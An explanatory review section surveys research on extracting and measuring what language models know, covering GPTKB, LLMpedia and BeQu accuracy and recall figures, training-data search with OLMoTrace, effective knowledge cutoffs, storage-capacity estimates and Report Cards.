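Most of this work comes from Simon Razniewski's group at TU Dresden and the research center ScaDS.AI. The group built all three large knowledge bases, tested whether the method is reproducible and proposed the twins. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025), the group's analysis of version 1.5, noted that nobody had done anything comparable with other models. The group also wrote *LLMpedia* (2026), which collects a model's knowledge as encyclopedia articles, and *Beyond Questions* (2026), which introduces BeQu, a way to evaluate what models state.

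Outsiders can check some of the results. The knowledge bases are free to download, and *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents a website that shows how the software made each merge. For instance, the software matched "The Big Apple" to New York City based on a triple contrasting it with the Emerald City.

Other researchers have mostly used the idea on a smaller scale. *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) applies it to single questions. In one example, the question is which play the dances in a piano transcription of Bernstein's *Symphonic Dances* were originally based on. The model starts from the names in the question, states that the dances come from *West Side Story*, and continues from there toward the play.

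*Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) is closer to GPTKB in its aim. Its software explores one topic using several questioning strategies and collects separate statements instead of triples. It stops when a round adds less than 1% to the collection or fewer than three new statements, among other conditions, and always stops after 15 rounds. These limits prevent endless runs like those of Llama 4 Scout, but the software may also stop because the strategy offers no new ways to ask, even though the model could still produce more statements. Neither project is a replication of GPTKB.

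Researchers also disagree about whether such a list contains knowledge at all. Fierro and colleagues criticized their peers for using the word loosely. Hu and colleagues concede that "belief base" would be an equally good name for GPTKB, because it contains false and inconsistent statements. They think it fits only one of the definitions in Fierro and colleagues' study, a minimal one that treats knowledge as a basic concept.

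## What the extracted facts show about accuracy and completeness

An extracted list of facts is useful as a description of a model's knowledge only if readers know how many of the statements are true and how much is missing. Three studies have measured one or both, but all three come from the group behind GPTKB, so none is an independent check.

### The audit of GPTKB 1.5

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* examines the 100 million triples that GPT-4.1 produced for GPTKB version 1.5. The team sampled 100 triples from each layer of the run and searched the web for each triple's subject and object. An LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B, used snippets from the top five results to label each triple true, plausible or false. It labeled about 75% true and 80.5% either true or plausible.

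The judge called the remaining fifth false, which is probably too many. When Hu and colleagues built the knowledge base, they checked 100 triples by hand and found 75 correct and only 14 incorrect. They couldn't decide about the other 11, mostly because part of the triple made no sense.

Accuracy varied somewhat by field:

| Field | Judged false | Judged plausible | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
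| Places | 17.5% | 6.8% | 75.7% |
| People | 19.3% | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Organizations | 20.0% | 7.8% | 72.2% |
| Business | 23.0% | 8.1% | 68.9% |
| Science | 23.8% | 5.6% | 70.6% |
| Sports | 24.1% | 8.4% | 67.5% |
| Politics | 27.3% | 0% | 72.7% |

The audit suggests that politics has the most false statements because the model mirrors polarized political debate, but a simpler explanation is that the sample was tiny. The three percentages exactly match 8 true and 3 false statements out of 11, although they would also fit a total of 22 or 33.

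Accuracy stayed about the same from layer to layer, even though the share of subjects with a Wikidata entry kept falling. This is surprising because models usually do worse on obscure subjects. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 chose which facts to state, and when it had little information about a village, it may have stated only safe ones, such as the country.

The team also collected 50 triples that they couldn't verify by hand and sorted them by problem. In 32 of them the object was wrong, though usually related to the right one. For example, GPT-4.1 named William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley, who died in 1901, had represented the 17th. Nine triples had a subject that was ambiguous, obscure or nonexistent.

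The last nine had a relation that made no sense, probably because the clean-up software had merged relations with similar names. In one, the "method" of the TV series *Connections* is "tt0078588", the show's number in the film database IMDb. Errors like this make GPT-4.1 look less accurate than it is.

### People, countries and fields

GPTKB 1.5 has 1,200,692 entries for people, about a fifth of the total. ChatGPT didn't give a number when the team asked how many individual people it knew. The audit treats 1.2 million as a minimum for how many people GPT-4.1 has learned something about.

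The figure could also be too high, because some of these people may not exist and others have several entries. About 112,000 subjects in the knowledge base have a relation such as "also known as" that leads to another entry, so the team estimated that duplicates inflate the total by at least 2%. The real share could be much larger. Version 2.0, which matches names during the run, reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities.

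The team looked for private details in the list and found only phone numbers for two people and an email address for one. This is reassuring about the list, but it doesn't show that the model contains no other private data. The model may have been trained to withhold such details, and the team didn't try to get around that.

Americans account for 31.5% of the stated nationalities but 4.3% of the world's population. For Indians the figures are 3.6% and 18.2%, and for Chinese people about 1% and 17.6%. World population is a rough standard because the list also includes historical and fictional people. The skew probably reflects who gets written about in English, which was also the language of the prompts.

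The gender ratio in GPTKB 1.5 may not reflect the share of women among the people it covers. The knowledge base has 196,000 statements that someone is female and 168,000 that someone is male, a female-to-male ratio of 1.16, compared with about 0.2 in Wikidata. The audit attributes this to efforts to reduce gender bias in the model. But only about 22% of the entries for people give a gender, and GPT-4.1 may have mentioned it more often for women. Among politicians with a stated gender, women outnumber men by about three to one, far from the real proportion.

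The first GPTKB, extracted from GPT-4o-mini, supports this explanation. It had 15,000 statements that a person was female and 8,000 that a person was male. Yet when Hu and colleagues classified people by first name, they classified 47% as male and 37% as female.

A sample of 1,000 entries from version 1.5 was 60% humanities, 24% arts and only 0.2% science. The shortage of science, which the audit calls a "critical knowledge gap", probably reflects the GPTKB prompt more than the model. The prompt accepts only named things, which rules out subjects such as photosynthesis.

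### Spouses and dates

If Marie Curie's entry names Pierre as her spouse, his entry should name her. In GPTKB 1.5, only 16% of spouse statements and 23% of sibling statements have a counterpart in the other direction.

To check whether the run had missed the other half of each pair, the team took 100 spouse statements without a counterpart and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing one. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, nothing in 13% and a wrong answer in the rest. The team concludes that the model can't judge whether a relation works both ways. The reversal curse, in which a model can recall a fact in only one direction, explains the result at least as well. Some of the original statements may also have been false, in which case there was no right answer.

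The extracted dates suggest that GPT-4.1's knowledge thins out well before OpenAI's stated cutoff of June 1, 2024. GPTKB 1.5 has 2.7 million triples with a date, and the number per year peaks at 2020, then drops steeply around the cutoff. GPT-4.1 dated 232 deaths to 2024, very few of them to June or later.

There are also sharp peaks at 1753 and 1758, the years when Carl Linnaeus published the books that founded the modern naming of plants and animals. Thousands of GPT-4.1's triples give 1753 or 1758 as the year someone first described a species. A test designer probably wouldn't have looked for this.

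### An encyclopedia written from memory

*LLMpedia* collects encyclopedia articles instead of triples. Three models wrote about 1.3 million articles without search. GPT-5-mini wrote about 1 million, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 120,000 each. The other articles were for smaller experiments. For each subject, the model planned a few section headings, wrote the article and linked words that deserved their own articles. Software removed duplicates and general words such as "engineer", and the remaining names became the next subjects. GPT-5-mini made 70 million links, which yielded 1.06 million new subjects.

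To check accuracy, the team randomly selected 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles. Wikipedia had articles on 567 of the subjects. For each of these subjects, GPT-4.1-nano extracted up to ten individual claims from GPT-5-mini's article and compared them with the Wikipedia article, which the software had looked up by the subject's name alone.

The judge could give a claim one of three labels. Suppose a claim gives 1920 as the year a school opened. If Wikipedia gives 1850, the claim is refuted. If Wikipedia mentions only that the school is in Paris, the claim is unverifiable, because the prompt barred the judge from treating missing information as refutation.

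On average, 68.4% of the claims in an article were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were unverifiable. (The project's demonstration paper, also called *LLMpedia*, describes a stratified audit of 2,010 subjects. That larger set includes articles chosen by their distance from the seed, whereas these percentages come from the random sample.)

The separate samples by distance show how the mix changes:

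| Steps from the seed | Subjects in Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The first row covers only ten articles, and the others about 100 to 180 each.

### What an unverifiable claim could be

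The table doesn't establish *LLMpedia*'s claim that the model isn't making more false claims at greater distances and that the evidence just doesn't cover what the model knows. A Wikipedia article about an obscure person is often too short to confirm or contradict a claim about where that person went to school. The refuted share could therefore stay near 1% even if the model made up more claims at greater distances.

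Between 68% and about 99% of GPT-5-mini's claims are correct, depending on how many of the unverifiable ones are true. The demonstration paper says, more cautiously, that the unverifiable claims may be obscure facts or plausible inventions.

More evidence narrows the range in some cases. For GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six open. Evidence from other websites supported five of those six.

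The team also used a list of 133 reputable websites to check subjects that Wikipedia lacks. Of the 433 such subjects in the random sample, 311 had usable evidence, which supported 57.6% of the claims, refuted 0.6% and neither supported nor refuted 41.8%. These percentages exclude the 122 subjects without usable evidence. If those subjects count as having no supported claims, outside sources could confirm about 57% of what GPT-5-mini wrote across all 1,000 articles.

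The judge also makes mistakes. A person reviewed 99 of its Wikipedia-based verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 29 of the supported ones, 27 of the refuted ones and 31 of the unverifiable ones. (The paper also reports that the reviewer considered only 24 claims refuted, which is inconsistent with agreeing on 27.) The 1.2% refuted share is especially sensitive to such errors. If one in 33 of the supported claims should have been marked refuted, that share would rise to more than 3%.

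### Three models and 7.3% of subjects

All three models started from the subject Vannevar Bush, but only 20,417 subjects appear in the first 120,000 articles of every model. That is 7.3% of the combined list, or 17% of each model's own list. *LLMpedia* attributes the low overlap to real differences in what the models know.

Much of the difference between models could come from the extraction procedure. Giordano and Razniewski found that two runs of the same model on ancient Babylon shared only about half their names. If three runs of one model each shared a random half of their names with each of the others, only about 14% of the combined list would appear in all three. The runs also stopped long before they ran out of subjects, so a town missing from Llama's first 120,000 articles might have appeared in the next 120,000.

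Wikipedia supported a larger share of each model's claims about the shared subjects than of the claims in a separate sample from the model's own list. The figures were 88.6% and 78.6% for GPT-5-mini, and 79.1% and 64.5% for Llama.

### Asking 20 models for everything they know

*Beyond Questions* measures how much a model leaves out, which neither the audit nor LLMpedia does. Its test, BeQu, uses the same open prompt as GPTKB. The team chose 10,000 subjects at random from Wikipedia, excluding short articles and ambiguous names, and ran the main comparison on 500 of them. Twenty models answered five times each.

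For each subject, software gathered the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Llama 4 Scout turned the article and the web snippets into a reference set averaging 110 triples per subject. An LLM judge, Gemma 4 26B, then assessed precision and recall. Precision here is the share of a model's triples that follow from passages in the gathered texts, and recall is the share of the reference triples that follow from the model's answer.

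| Model | Triples per subject | Precision | Contradicted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 64.0% | 8.8% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 84.4% | 6.7% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 55.1% | 14.4% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4 | 92.8% | 3.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 27.6% | 18.1% | 5.6% |

GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision of the 20 models and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, but no model did well on both. GPT-5 Nano's precision is less impressive because a model's output can be limited to its highest-confidence claims when it makes only four about a subject.

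A separate test of three models covered 100 subjects in each of ten categories. All three did best on events and worst on people. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, compared with at most 16 subjects in any other category. The team suspects that safety training makes it withhold facts about people. That can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout also did worst on people.

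The same three models received the names of 100 things that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the Milan Flying Public Transport System. The prompt told them to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject.

| Model | Nonexistent things it described | Triples it invented |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 |

GPT-5.4 gave no facts about 32 real people but made up facts about 22 things that don't exist. Its failure to give facts is weak evidence that a subject is unreal or unknown, and getting facts from it doesn't prove that the subject exists.

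All these models came out before GPT-6, Gemini 4 and the latest Claude models, which may do better. But newer models still make factual errors. When Giordano and colleagues extracted facts about San Francisco from GPT-6-Luna, it placed the two wings of the Transamerica Pyramid near its base, although they are near the top.

### A fifth false, or one in a hundred

The judge in the GPTKB audit called almost 20% of statements false, while the judge in LLMpedia refuted 1.2%. The studies differ in almost every respect:

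| | GPTKB 1.5 audit | LLMpedia | BeQu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini | 20 models |
| Statements | Triples | Claims picked from articles | Triples |
| Subjects | Any that the run reached | Those in Wikipedia | Sampled from Wikipedia |
| Evidence | Five search snippets | The Wikipedia article | Ten passages from Wikipedia and the web |
| Labels | True, plausible, false | Supported, refuted, unverifiable | Supported, contradicted, undecided |
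| Judge | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemma 4 26B |
| False, refuted or contradicted | 19.5% | 1.2% | 11.5% overall |

The labels probably affected the results a great deal. The audit had no label for missing evidence, so if the snippets didn't mention a fact, the judge still had to choose between true, plausible and false. For the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues used the same judge and the same kind of evidence on GPT-4o-mini's triples, but with four labels. The judge called 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. By the false share alone, GPT-4o-mini would look almost three times as reliable as GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

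However, labels can't explain all the errors. Hu and colleagues checked triples from GPT-4.1 by hand and found 14% incorrect, even though they could mark cases as undecided. BeQu's judge, which also had a label for undecided cases, found 6.7% of GPT-5.4's triples contradicted by the texts.

Some of the remaining difference may come from the kind of statement being checked. In LLMpedia, the judge first chose up to ten claims from an article of roughly 900 words, skipping vague or hedged ones. It may have favored basic facts that the model got right. A triple can also be wrong in ways a sentence can't, as with the "method" of *Connections*.

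The choice of subjects seems to matter less. LLMpedia's main result covers only subjects in Wikipedia, but the refuted share was even lower for subjects outside Wikipedia.

GPT-5-mini's error rate also varied with the setup. In a preliminary test on 500 articles, with the same writing settings as the main run, the judge refuted 4.5% of the model's claims. When the model reasoned a little more before writing, the judge refuted 8.2%. *LLMpedia* attributes the increase to speculative detail from the extra reasoning. No study has put the same statements through two of these checks, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

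The word "precision" adds to the confusion. LLMpedia leaves unverifiable claims out of it:

precision = supported / (supported + refuted)

BeQu divides by all the statements instead. Applying both rules to both studies gives:

| Rule | GPT-5-mini in LLMpedia | GPT-5.4 in BeQu |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, out of all statements | 68.4% | 84.4% |
| Supported, out of supported and refuted | 97.1% | 92.6% |

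GPT-5.4 scores much higher than the other model under the first rule and lower under the second. The subjects and judges differ too, so neither row compares the two models fairly. But a reader who saw 97.1% in one paper and 84.4% in the other could easily conclude that the smaller model was more accurate.

### The comparison with MMLU

GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 75% of its sampled triples were true. *LLMpedia* makes a similar comparison for GPT-5-mini, whose result of 68.4% was more than 21 points below its MMLU score. Both papers conclude that benchmarks make models look more reliable than they are.

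The percentages measure different things. On MMLU the right answer is among the options, so a model that knew 87% of the answers could reach about 90% by guessing the rest. In an open answer, the model has to produce the fact itself. It also selects which facts to include. It can reach high accuracy by stating only safe facts, but this is harder when it has to fill a whole encyclopedia article with detail.

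Every MMLU question has an answer key, so each response is either right or wrong. LLMpedia's 68.4% counts unverifiable claims the same way as refuted ones. Excluding the unverifiable claims raises the figure to 97.1%, above the MMLU score. The size and even the direction of the gap between the two scores therefore depend on how many of the unverifiable claims are true. LLMpedia attributes the gap to claims that the evidence couldn't settle rather than to false ones, so the gap is an odd basis for calling the model less reliable.

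The comparison for GPT-4.1 is somewhat stronger, because the manual check found 14% of its triples wrong. But some of those errors probably came from the clean-up software, and exam questions cover different subjects from a list full of villages and films. Neither paper includes a fair test, which would cover the same subjects in both formats by using multiple-choice questions about the people and places in the sampled articles.

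A customer who sees that a model scored 90% on MMLU shouldn't expect to be able to confirm nine out of ten statements in an article the model writes from memory.

### Why low recall doesn't mean low knowledge

BeQu's best recall, 34.9%, is the share of reference facts from Wikipedia and the web that the model stated, not the share of what it knows. Suppose a reference set has 100 facts about a composer. One model holds 30 of them and states 25. Another holds 90 and also states 25. Both have a recall of 25%, although the first stated 83% of the reference facts it holds and the second only 28%. To tell the two models apart, a tester would have to ask specific questions about the other 75 facts, as Calderon and colleagues did with facts from Wikipedia.

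The reference set has flaws too. Only about 17 of its 110 triples per subject come from the Wikipedia article, and the rest come from web snippets. When the team gave the judge the reference triples as if a model had stated them, the judge confirmed 91.2% of those from Wikipedia but only 56.2% of those from the web. Some were off topic or garbled, and for others the software hadn't found the right passage. A model could reasonably omit many of them.

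Recall also depends on the size of the reference set. In a test on 100 subjects, 20 web documents contained 41% of the information in 200 documents. A longer reference set would include more minor details, so recall would probably fall for the same models. The scores are better suited to comparing models, because all of them were measured against the same list.

### What a missing entry means

Changing a model's settings can make its list of facts much longer or shorter. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of BeQu's 500 subjects. At high effort, it returned nothing for only 15. Recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. Opus could evidently give some facts about most of the subjects it had left blank at low effort, though not all of its answers were right.

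The wording of the prompt has a similar effect. GPT-5.4's recall was about 25% with the open prompt but 11.7% when the team limited it to a fixed set of relations from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for describing web pages. The number of facts extracted also varies with language. Giordano and colleagues extracted 51,200 facts about San Francisco from Gemma 4 26B in English and 63,900 in Spanish.

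Results for successive OpenAI models are especially hard to explain by knowledge alone. On 200 subjects, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.417 for GPT-5.1 and 0.234 for GPT-5.2, then rose back to 0.443 in later models. The drop came from recall, which was only 13.5% for GPT-5.2, although its precision was the highest of the nine models compared. OpenAI is unlikely to have removed a large share of the model's facts and then put them back, and GPT-5.2 had encoded about 93% of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. *Beyond Questions* suggests that GPT-5.2 answered more conservatively.

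An extracted inventory is therefore a record of a model's output under one prompt and one set of settings. An entry is direct evidence that the model produced the statement, if the software copied and matched it correctly. A missing entry proves much less. If a hospital finds no entry for a drug, it can't assume that the model knows nothing about the drug or will decline to answer. When a doctor asks directly, the model may give the right dose or a wrong one.

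## Other ways to document what a model knows

Besides extracting a model's statements, researchers have tried searching its training text, dating its knowledge, estimating how much its weights can store, and describing its strengths and weaknesses in prose.

### Searching the training text

If a developer publishes a model's training text, anyone can check whether a fact is in it, but the size of the text makes this difficult. The training text of the open model OLMo 2 32B Instruct, for example, contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

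*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a search engine introduced in *Infini-gram* (2024). The engine's index lists every position in the training text, sorted by the tokens that follow each one. All occurrences of "the Danube flows through" are therefore next to one another in the index, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, and the software can go straight to them.

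OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an OLMo answer that appear word for word in the training text. It keeps long stretches with unusual words, fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by relevance. Tracing an answer of average length takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool showed documents containing the same phrase.

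A match shows where the model could have learned something, but not that it learned it there. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as the cause of an answer or as support for it. A search can also miss a source that uses different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to identify the source of longer pieces of code with renamed variables, because each new name broke up the match.

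In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model learns what appears in its training text. They counted how many times particular names and concepts appear in OLMo 2's training text, then had another model write four-option questions from passages in that text. For comparison, they also asked about events that happened after OLMo 2's release.

| OLMo 2 model | Subjects that appear often | Subjects that appear once | Events after release |
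|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 87% | 54% | 33% to 34% |
| 13B | 88% | 61% | 36% to 38% |
| 32B | 92% | 68% | 44% |

With a correction for guessing, the smallest model could answer about 38% of questions on subjects that appeared once in its training text, and the largest could answer about 58%. Finding a fact about a rare subject in the training text is therefore weak evidence that the model can state it. Some of these subjects may have appeared more often under other names, because the count included only exact matches.

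The last column shows that multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. Ye and colleagues kept only questions that all three models had failed in 11 open-ended attempts each. The 32B model still picked the right option 44% of the time, presumably by ruling out unlikely ones.

*LMEnt* (2025) suggests that when a fact appears during training and how the text refers to its subject may affect learning, as well as how often the fact appears. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that existing models trained further on new documents never learned about some rare subjects, and that their gains on common subjects faded as training went on.

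A search is better at showing what a model hasn't read. If no form of a person's name occurs in the training text, the model hasn't read about that person, though it may still guess correctly. But most developers keep their training text private, and the public summaries that EU law requires don't include the documents. Anyone with a model's full training data can use OLMoTrace with that model, so a company such as OpenAI could run the same kind of search internally.

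### Dating the knowledge

A developer usually states one knowledge cutoff for the whole model. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed that the effective cutoff for a particular source can be years earlier. Their method uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = e^(average penalty per token)

Perplexity is calculated from the same penalty that training reduces. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 25%, its perplexity on that text is 4. Perplexity is usually lower on text that closely resembles the training text.

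"Dated Data" collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured language models' perplexity on each version. The month with the lowest average perplexity is a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Three models trained on the Pile dataset had an effective cutoff around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in 2019.

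To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of public training data. Recent collections of web pages contained many old copies of Wikipedia articles, and the software that removes duplicates had missed copies with small differences. The old versions therefore outnumbered the new ones.

An effective cutoff of 2019 means that, on average, RedPajama predicts the 2019 wording best. The model may still contain information about 2022. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied the method to five more models. It also tested small OLMo 2 models on 18 facts that change regularly, each in three wordings, and found that the answers didn't point clearly to a single year.

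Perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, graded the answers from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find dates when the average score dropped. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, although the paper gives OpenAI's stated cutoff as July 2024.

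Claude Sonnet 4's average fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, just before its stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such steps may reflect separate phases of training. But in their results, Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and two Mistral models also drop in the second half of February 2023, and it seems unlikely that four companies ended a phase of training at the same point. The questions may have become harder from that date, or less news text may have been available for training, though some models, including Grok 4, don't show the drop.

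A developer can also train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date. The drop in correct answers then marks where the refusals start, regardless of what the model has stored.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids most refusals by using multiple choice. It has 200 questions on financial news and markets for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The paper fits a curve with a high level, a decline and a low level, and reports the first month at the low level. To see how much that month depends on the choice of questions, it repeats the analysis on 1,000 random resamples. The last column gives the middle 90% of the results.

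| Model | Developer's cutoff | First month at the low level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

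The measured cutoff dates are mostly close to the developers' dates, but they mark the end of a decline that may have started much earlier. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached the low level. Similarly, the dates in GPTKB 1.5 became less frequent before GPT-4.1's stated cutoff.

The model may also know little about the months before the decline. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37% on the questions for January 2025, the last month before its scores fell. Adjusted for guessing, that score means it knew about 16% of the answers.

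*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff. The release date is the only firm limit, provided the developer doesn't later change the weights or the standing instructions.

### Estimating how much a model can store

Information theory measures facts in bits. If a fact has D equally likely values, recording the right one takes log₂ D bits, so one of eight options takes three bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored and divided by its number of parameters. The result was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

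Their biographies make it possible to turn bits into a rough number of facts:

| Fact about a person | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| **Average** | | **9.3** |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but the employer determines the city, so it takes no extra bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, or about 1.5 billion facts at 9.3 bits each.

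That number is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for a real model. It leaves out the bits needed to store the names, and most facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in real training text. Text without useful facts also takes up capacity. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token, which could work much like a web address, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

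The number of bits per parameter also depends on how researchers measure it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings. These contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The researchers measured how much the model shortened a description of the strings, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in a similar experiment with a different setup. For the model with 7 billion parameters, these figures correspond to about 2.7 billion and 600 million facts.

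Another experiment implies far fewer facts. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters to memorize all of Wikidata if training went through it 100 times. The paper counts about 15 billion triples in Wikidata, many more than the number of statements, because the database format splits a statement into several triples. That works out to 67 parameters per triple, so 7 billion parameters would hold about 105 million triples. The 1,000 billion figure comes from extending a line fitted to models with less than a thousandth as many parameters, so it is also very rough.

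Developers of closed models usually keep the number of parameters secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates it from a model's answers to 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, so a closed model's score can be converted into an equivalent size. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion.

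Refusals also distort these estimates. Claude Opus 4.5 was estimated at about 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and doesn't conclude that the model shrank.

The same study found that newer open models hold barely more facts than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. A buyer who replaces a large old model with a small new one may therefore get equally good reasoning but fewer facts.

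A model's capacity is a poor guide to how complete an extracted list of its facts is. The study's estimate for GPT-4.1 is about 2.2 trillion parameters, which at 2 bits each could hold some 470 billion facts. GPTKB 1.5 has 100 million triples from the same model. The extraction surely missed a lot, but the weights also have to store grammar and reasoning skills, and nobody knows how much of the capacity holds facts. Two models with equal capacity can also hold entirely different facts, as can two models with equal test scores.

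### Describing a model in prose

In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used one language model to describe another's strengths and weaknesses in a subject. The first model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a few of the other model's test answers at a time, drafted comments and merged them into a card with about ten entries. A teacher could learn more from such a card than from a score of 80%. For example, the physics card for Llama 3 70B lists a solid grasp of Newton's laws but also mistakes in identifying the pairs of forces in the third law.

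To test whether the cards were specific, the team gave another model two cards and two sets of answers to a three-question quiz, and asked it to match each card to a set of answers. Random matching would be right 50% of the time. The team also tried a simple rule that ignored the cards and assigned the better answers to the model with the higher overall score.

| Subject | With the cards | With the simple rule |
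|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 75% | 72% |
| High school physics | 73% | 70% |
| High school biology | 62% | 62% |
| High school world history | 62% | 61% |

Yang and colleagues chose biology and history to represent recall of facts, and there the cards were hardly more useful than knowing which model had scored higher. That may be because gaps in factual knowledge are scattered. One sentence can describe a model's tendency to confuse two forces, but not its errors on 40 unrelated dates.

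To test whether the cards were faithful, the team had a judge compare pairs of them and decide which model was better, then compared the resulting ranking with one based on the models' actual answers. The cards matched that ranking better than either general popularity ratings or a few sample answers did. But a card can rank a model correctly and still be wrong about what it knows on a specific topic, such as Newton's third law. In a separate check, 18 volunteers gave excerpts from the cards average ratings above 4 out of 5 for relevance, informativeness and clarity.

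A Report Card also has the same blind spots as the test whose answers it summarizes.

*Knowledge Cards* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes using cards to give an AI system knowledge that an expert has approved. One example helps a wind-farm operator's AI agent interpret a vibration alarm. It lists the signs of a damaged gearbox bearing, the sources for each claim and the cases in which the diagnosis doesn't apply, such as when someone has greased the bearing in the past 48 hours. The operator can see from the card what the agent was told about bearings, but not what the underlying model learned about them in training, which may contradict the card.

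### How the methods compare

Some of these methods would be more informative together. For an open model, researchers could extract a list of statements and search the training text for each false one. The model may have copied the errors that appear there, while errors that don't appear in any wording probably originated with the model.

The table compares the four approaches with fixed-question tests and materialization. Costs are for documenting one model, unless the table notes otherwise.

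| Method | Names individual facts? | Checks their truth? | Shows absence? | Works without weights or training data? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data search | Finds passages, which the model may not have learned | No | Shows that wording is absent from the training text, not that the model can't state the fact | No, it needs the training data | For OLMo, a server with 40 terabytes of fast storage, then seconds per answer |
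| Effective cutoffs | No, it gives dates | Only in the versions that use questions | Only roughly, for a whole period | Yes with questions, but perplexity needs the model's probabilities | Thousands of short questions, or perplexity measurements on many dated texts |
| Storage estimates | No, it gives a quantity | Only for the questions used to estimate size | No | Yes for estimating size from answers | 1,400 questions, after other researchers have trained or tested many models |
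| Report Cards | Rarely, it describes topics and skills | Indirectly, through the test answers | Suggests weak topics | Yes | A set of test answers and a model to summarize them |
| Fixed-question tests | Only if the tester publishes each answer | Yes | No, a wrong answer may be a failure to retrieve the fact | Yes | Cheap to run, but expensive to write and check |
| Materialization | Yes, up to about 100 million triples | No, that takes a separate check | No | Yes | About $3,500 to $14,000 for each of the large GPTKB runs |
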